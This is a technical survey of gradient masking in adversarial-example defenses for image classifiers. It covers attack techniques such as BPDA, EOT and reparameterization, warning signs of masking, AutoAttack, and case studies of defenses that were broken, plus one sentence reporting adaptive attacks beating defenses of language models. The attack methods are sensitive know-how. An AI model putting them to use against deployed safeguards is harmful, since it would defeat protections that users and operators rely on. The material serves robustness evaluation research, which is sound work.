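Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resized each ImageNet photograph from 299 pixels across to a random size of up to 330, then placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame of zeros, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. They wrote that an attack on all of them at once was "computationally impossible" and "may not even converge", so their strongest test used 21 fixed patterns instead. An iterative attack reduced an Inception v3 network's accuracy to 0.6% on those 21 patterns, but only to 62.9% on patterns drawn at random, because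 the attack had overfitted to the 21. FGSM with a budget of 10/255 reduced accuracy on random patterns further, to 32.8%.

Athalye and colleagues applied EOT, which samples the patterns rather than going through all of them. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0% with a slightly smaller budget, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten random draws.

The other randomized defense comes from *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018). It switches off random neurons in each layer of a trained network. Neurons with strong outputs are more likely to stay on, and the method scales up the outputs of the remaining neurons to compensate. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step of their attack and reported that accuracy fell to 0%.

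They also wrote that Dhillon's team had tested the defense with only a single gradient step. That is true of most of the tests, but Dhillon and colleagues did report one iterative attack. With a budget of 4/256, the defended network kept 76.7% accuracy when the attack used the defended network's gradients, but 50.8% when it used the undefended network's. This was suspicious because the attack that ignored the defense was stronger. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the result to the computation and noise involved in attacking a randomized network, which is a fair description of masking.

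*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) reported that the 2018 attack had broken a faulty copy of the defense. The original defense averages its output over many random runs, but Carlini's copy left this out. To restore normal accuracy, the copy had to draw twice as many neurons per layer, so it switched off too few of them. The 2018 attack mostly failed against the correct version. Even after 10,000 steps, it put fewer than half of the images into the chosen wrong class, while examples made on the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time.

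That gap led Dhillon and Carlini to try BPDA. They kept the random pruning in the forward pass but removed it from the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. The 2018 paper had therefore reached the right conclusion from an incorrect experiment. Dhillon and Carlini note that nobody would have found the mistake if both teams had not released their code, and they warn that careless use of BPDA often makes an attack worse.

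### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Two of the defenses try to clean the image before classifying it. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) argues that adversarial examples are improbable images compared with those in the training data. It uses a generative model, a network that has learned what typical images look like, to search near the input for a more probable image, and passes that to the classifier. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses a generator G that turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The defense searches for the z whose image G(z) is closest to the input and classifies G(z) instead.

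Both searches run a network many times in a row. To get a gradient for the original pixels, the attacker has to differentiate through the whole search, which means multiplying one factor per step. The product can easily become too small or too large to be much use. If each factor were 0.9, the product after 200 steps would be about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and if each were 1.1, it would be about 2 × 10⁸.

Reparameterization avoids the search. The attacker looks for a function h whose outputs the cleaning step g leaves alone, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker then writes the altered image as h(z) and adjusts z instead of the pixels. The defended classifier's output f(g(h(z))) is now simply f(h(z)), which contains no search. For Defense-GAN the natural choice of h is the generator itself. A perfect search would return an image that the generator made unchanged, since nothing could be closer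 to it. The attacker minimizes

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where the first term keeps the result close to the original image x, ℓ is small when the classifier is wrong, and c sets the balance between them.

Using reparameterization, Athalye and colleagues found such an adversarial example for every MNIST digit they tried. The average Euclidean distance was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended classifier, so even an ideal Defense-GAN would have added only modest robustness. The attack failed against the real Defense-GAN because the defense's imperfect search tends to return a slightly different image from the one it receives, which spoils the perturbation. Against this real version, they used BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time at a distance of up to about 4.

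BPDA also broke PixelDefend. Song's team had reported 46% accuracy at ε = 0.031 and had dismissed attacks on the complete system because its gradients vanish and take a lot of computation. Accuracy dropped to 9% when BPDA replaced the search with the identity function on the backward pass. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made it no more robust than adversarial training alone.

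### Five warning signs

In several cases the defenders' own results already contained evidence of masking. Athalye and colleagues list five signs to look for:

1. A single-step attack works better than an iterative one. The iterative attack can do more, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck. The results for random resizing look like this (32.8% accuracy under FGSM and 62.9% under the iterative attack), although the comparison is loose, because that iterative attack looks for the smallest change that works and FGSM uses its whole budget.
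2. A black-box attack works better than a white-box one. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, so this should not happen unless the gradients are misleading. Examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the thermometer-encoded one to 67%, while the direct attack left it at 80%.
3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. With no limit, an attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else, so a working attack should always succeed. In the Defense-GAN paper, an unlimited attack fooled the weakest version 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%.
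4. Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. If 100,000 random points within the budget include an error, a search that follows the gradient should have found one too.
5. A larger budget does not make the attack more successful. Every change that a small budget allows is also possible with a larger one, so success should never fall, and with a much larger budget it should rise clearly.

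They caution that these signs may not catch every case.

### What survived

Two of the nine defenses showed no sign of obfuscated gradients, and both were forms of adversarial training. Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained their network on PGD examples, and on CIFAR-10 it kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031. The attacks fooled it no more often than Madry's team had said they would. The team had also run all the tests listed above before publishing. Athalye and colleagues note that adversarial training was hard to do on ImageNet at the time, and that training on small changes to every pixel gave only limited protection when an attacker measured the perturbation in some other way.

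The claims made for cascade adversarial training also held up, but they were much weaker. The method trains one network, uses an iterative attack to generate adversarial examples on it, and adds these to the training data of a second network, which otherwise trains on single-step examples. The second network's accuracy under attack was about 15% at ε = 0.015, where PGD training kept over 70%. The claims held up because the method's developers had already tested their network with one of Carlini and Wagner's strong iterative attacks and reported the poor result.

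### Limits of the case study

All nine papers came from one conference in one year, so the seven-out-of-nine share is a weak basis for estimating how common masking was elsewhere. Athalye and colleagues left out two ICLR defenses that came with proofs, so the result doesn't cover certified defenses. They also left out ensemble adversarial training, which claimed only black-box robustness.

They also built the attacks by hand, which meant studying each defense, finding the component that hid the gradient and choosing a stand-in for it. A less skilled attacker might have concluded that Defense-GAN or PixelDefend worked. Only four of the nine teams had released complete source code by then, so several of the attacks targeted copies. The attackers checked that they could reproduce the original claims and showed their results to the defenses' authors, but these checks didn't catch the fault in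 the copy of stochastic activation pruning.

When a defense had several parts, the attackers usually broke each part separately. They acknowledge this in their slides, but argue that combining weak defenses rarely produces a strong one unless each part covers another's weakness. They also acknowledge that they mostly didn't test the defenses together with adversarial training. They did test adversarial training combined with thermometer encoding and with PixelDefend, and these combinations were no better than adversarial training alone.

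## How are defenses tested for gradient masking now?

Athalye and colleagues ended their 2018 paper by advising people who propose defenses to state a threat model (what the attacker knows and may change) and make testable claims, such as a given accuracy at a given ε. They also recommended releasing the code and trained models, and running adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defense by someone who knows how it works.

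The last piece of advice concerns how to add up the results. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on images 1 to 50 of a test set of 100, and another fools it on images 51 to 100. Each attack leaves 50% accuracy. But a real attacker can try both on every image, which leaves 0%. Testers should therefore take the worst result for each image before averaging:

robust accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ minₐ [f(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

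Here a ranges over the attacks, N is the number of images, and the bracket is 1 if the classifier f still gives the correct label and 0 if it doesn't.

### Why a checklist was not enough

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned this advice into a long checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The checklist made the five warning signs into routine tests and added others, such as checking that more steps no longer improve the attack and trying attacks that use no gradients.

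A year later Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences and broke them all. Most of the defenders knew the advice and had tried adaptive attacks of their own, but these were incomplete. Some reused the 2018 attack techniques on defenses they didn't fit. Others attacked only part of the defense, or maximized a loss that could rise without the classifier making an error.

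One of the thirteen defenses, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The loss jumps whenever the set of winners changes, so the gradient at a single point is nearly useless. The attackers instead estimated the overall slope from the network's outputs at many nearby points, and accuracy fell almost to zero. That method would not have helped against most of the other defenses. Tramèr and Carlini's team concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, which also explains why a checklist had not protected the defenders.

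Fixed tests have also made defenses of language models look more robust than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to twelve such defenses. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the originally reported success rates were near zero for most.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Many evaluations failed simply because the defenders had tuned a standard attack badly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-Free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) addressed this with AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that need no tuning. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

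Two of them are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. One version uses the cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which depends on the softmax probabilities. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max z_j) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, the maximum runs over the other classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. With logits of 5, 0 and −3, where the first class is correct, the DLR is −5/8. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the DLR unchanged, while the cross-entropy falls from 0.007 to almost zero. The DLR therefore still has a usable gradient in a distilled network, whose large logits saturate the softmax. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because, with the second-largest, the ratio would always be 1 for a correctly classified image.

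The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. It uses gradients too, but of differences between logits. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so flat or misleading ones can't stop it. It recolors random square patches of the image and keeps a change if it makes the classifier's output worse, but it needs thousands of tries.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. RobustBench, a public ranking that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues started the same year, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The ranking excludes defenses that make random choices, have gradients that are generally zero, or run an optimization loop before classifying, because AutoAttack can badly overestimate their robustness.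 It also accepts lower accuracy figures from adaptive attacks.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Randomness was one reason AutoAttack gave a misleading result for Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defense that Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in August 2024. The defense gives a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and makes a prediction at several of the network's layers. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. It shifts the scores so that each layer's top score is zero, shifts them again so that each class's top score across the layers is zero, and then outputs the third-highest score for each class. This prevents any single layer from deciding the result. But the gradient passes through only a few selected scores, and the selection can change suddenly as the image changes.

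The defense deserved to be taken seriously because cat-like features appear when an attacker starts from a blank image and pushes it towards "cat" with no limit on the size of the change. This suggests that the gradients are useful, and researchers had seen such features in robust models.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) showed that two existing tests would have exposed the masking. The first plots the loss on a plane through an image, with one axis pointing towards an adversarial example. They found a surface full of spikes, most of which vanished when they held the random choices fixed. The second, a unit test by Zimmermann and colleagues, replaces the network's last layer and retrains it so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. The attack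 found only 60% of these examples, so it was too weak to support any claim of robustness.

They then strengthened the attack in stages. The figures show accuracy in percent at ε = 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| The same, on a copy that averages the scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
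| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with further tuning and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Combined with a second attack, based on APGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The evaluation used only existing techniques. Generating the adversarial examples without CrossMax lowered accuracy by a further 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100, which shows that CrossMax had hidden usable gradients. Each figure comes from only 100 images, but the gap of about 50 points on CIFAR-10 is far larger than the variation between runs.

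In the first version of the evaluation, each stage of the attack applied the limit on changes from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the limit. Fort found this error. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

### Zero gradients in ordinary models

Masking can also occur in undefended models. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained standard classifiers to detect whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is easy, so the networks became extremely confident. For one image, a network produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6, and the computer rounded the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero, as happens in distilled networks. A similar-looking image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a nonzero gradient.

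APGD with the cross-entropy loss left one ResNet-20 with 100% accuracy even at ε = 255/255, which allows the attacker to replace the whole image. Another ResNet-20, trained on a harder set of marks, had 16.8% accuracy at ε = 4/255 and 64.4% at 255/255, so the attack did worse with a larger budget.

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss solves the problem but needs at least three classes, and a ballot bubble has only two, filled or empty. Mahmood and colleagues therefore kept only the numerator, the difference between the two logits. With this loss, accuracy fell to 0% for both networks at a perturbation budget of 255/255, and for the second network at every budget they tried. They believe this is the first report of such masking in undefended classifiers.

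### A gradient no better than noise

Another way to check for masking is to discard the gradient and see whether the attack gets weaker. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) did this in *Keep It Real*, a study of defenses that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. With a compression model called Hyperprior in front, an ImageNet classifier kept 79.18% accuracy under 400 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, almost the same as its accuracy with no attack. When they replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random noise, accuracy was 78.74%, so the real gradient had not helped the attacker.

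BPDA, the 2018 technique that uses a substitute gradient, broke the defense. Accuracy fell to 3.18% when the attack treated the compression as leaving the image unchanged, and to 0.02% when it used the gradient of a network trained to imitate Hyperprior.

Räber and colleagues argue that compression models which fill in realistic detail offer some real protection. Under 400 steps of PGD at ε = 4/255, one such model, CRDR, kept 19.22% accuracy in its most realistic setting, compared with 7.68% in its least realistic one. Attacks usually worked better with CRDR's own gradient than with substitutes, which is decent evidence that the gradient is informative. But with only 10 steps, as in most of their other tests, accuracy in the most realistic setting was much higher, at 36.10%.

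They also argue that because CRDR fails at large budgets, its accuracy at small ones is probably genuine. That inference is weak, because attacks with no budget limit also worked on Ensemble Everything Everywhere, whose accuracy at 8/255 was mostly an illusion.

### Does passing the five signs prove a defense sound?

The five signs mostly compare attacks with one another, and the attacks can rank in the expected order even if all of them are too weak. Feature Scatter, a training method from 2019, is an example. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 as 71.5% under FGSM and 67.5% under PGD, so the iterative attack was stronger, as expected. A black-box attack did about as well as PGD (67.0%), a larger budget lowered accuracy, and an unlimited attack reduced it to 0%. AutoAttack still reduced accuracy at ε = 8/255 to 39.0%.

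Some recent papers nevertheless use the signs as proof. *MPD-SGR* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a defense for spiking neural networks, whose neurons send a pulse only when an internal potential crosses a threshold. Such a step has no useful slope, so training uses a made-up slope called a surrogate gradient, which in this paper is nonzero only near the threshold. The method trains the network to keep the potentials out of that zone. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 7-step PGD rose from 0.88% to 20.55%.

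Keeping potentials away from the threshold may make the neurons harder to flip, which would be real robustness. But it also shrinks the gradient the attack uses. Jiang and colleagues rule out masking with a table that has "Pass" beside all five signs. One sign requires a random search, but they report none, reasoning that the search matters only if gradient attacks fail. For the unlimited attack, they accept a fall to 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing, although a working unlimited attack should reduce accuracy to 0%.

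The more serious gap is that an attacker can choose a different surrogate. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) compares seven surrogates in the backward pass, with the network unchanged, and reports that the choice "hugely impacts" the attack's success. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) reports that attacks are stronger when they vary the surrogate's shape than when they reuse the one from training. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) presents an attack built for surrogate gradients that have become "invisible". Jiang's team also tried a second approximation, based on how often neurons fire, and it gave a weaker attack than the first, leaving 27.18% accuracy. This is some evidence against masking, but two approximations are a limited test of a defense that works by shrinking one of them.

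Other papers rely on the size of the gradient. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) uses gradient norms to check that the sparse gradients of some undefended spiking networks do not come from masking. A norm near zero suggests masking, but a larger norm is only weak evidence against it, since FGSM training made the gradients of Inception v3 both larger and less useful for attacks.

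Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, went further. Their defense puts small filters in front of a classifier and trains them so that their gradients point in different directions. Without the training terms that separate the gradients, a ResNet kept 3.70% accuracy under an adaptive attack, and with them it kept 53.78%. This might mean that no single perturbation fools all the filters, or only that the attack can no longer find one. To rule out masking, they report three checks on the gradients, and all three are weaker than they look:

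- The gradients had a median length of 1.67, neither vanishing nor exploding, but a gradient of normal length can still point the wrong way.
- The computed slope along random directions differed from the measured slope by a median of 0.005 to 0.008. For an image with 224 × 224 × 3 values, a gradient of length 1.67 has a typical slope of only about 0.004 along a random direction of length 1. The error is thus at least as large as the quantity it concerns.
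- The loss looked smooth on a plane around the image. But the plot extends only about 0.012 along each random direction, if these have length 1, while changing every value by the full budget of 4/255 moves the image a distance of about 6.

None of this shows that DRIFT fails. An attack aimed at the filters' disagreement, or the unit test that exposed Ensemble Everything Everywhere, would be much more informative.

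Researchers sometimes find a warning sign of gradient masking but discount it. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked EMS-YOLO, a spiking network that detects objects in photographs. A 10-step PGD attack reduced its accuracy score from 0.528 to 0.042, but a stronger 100-step attack reduced it only to 0.056. They argue that the gradients are informative, partly because more steps remove more of the network's detections.

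The difference in accuracy is weak evidence of masking because it is smaller than the variation of up to 0.03 between runs without an attack. The attack also doesn't target accuracy directly. It is designed to lower the network's confidence in its detections. The number of detections is only a proxy for total confidence, but it gives a clearer warning sign. The 10-step attack removed 75.4% of detections at ε = 2/255 but only 29.0% at 8/255, so it did worse with a larger budget. It had probably got stuck, since the 100-step attack removed 89.0%.

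### Measuring masking by degree

Gomes proposed replacing yes-or-no signs with a score. The simplest of the successful ones is the cosine of the angle between the perturbations that FGSM and a 10-step PGD attack find for the same image, averaged over many images. If the first gradient is a good guide, the two point in similar directions and the score is high. A related score measures how much PGD's perturbation changes direction from one step to the next. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with accuracy in percent:

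| Network | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 | 0.72 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5 | 67.5 | 39.0 | 0.48 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0 | 73.5 | 39.0 | 0.45 |
| FGSM training, after catastrophic overfitting | 73.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary training | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.06 |

The score separates the first four networks well, placing Feature Scatter and a similar method, Adversarial Interpolation, between the robust network and the collapsed one. It also takes far less compute than AutoAttack. But the ordinary network scores as low as the collapsed one, although it has no defense and PGD fools it every time. A low score therefore shows that the first gradient is a poor guide, which is also true of many networks that are easy to attack.

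The score also depends on PGD finding a good direction. If a defense defeats PGD as well, as Hyperprior did, the score compares FGSM with an attack that has failed. Gomes notes that the values rest more on intuition and experiment than on theory, and that they vary between network designs, so a tester first needs a robust network of the same design for comparison.
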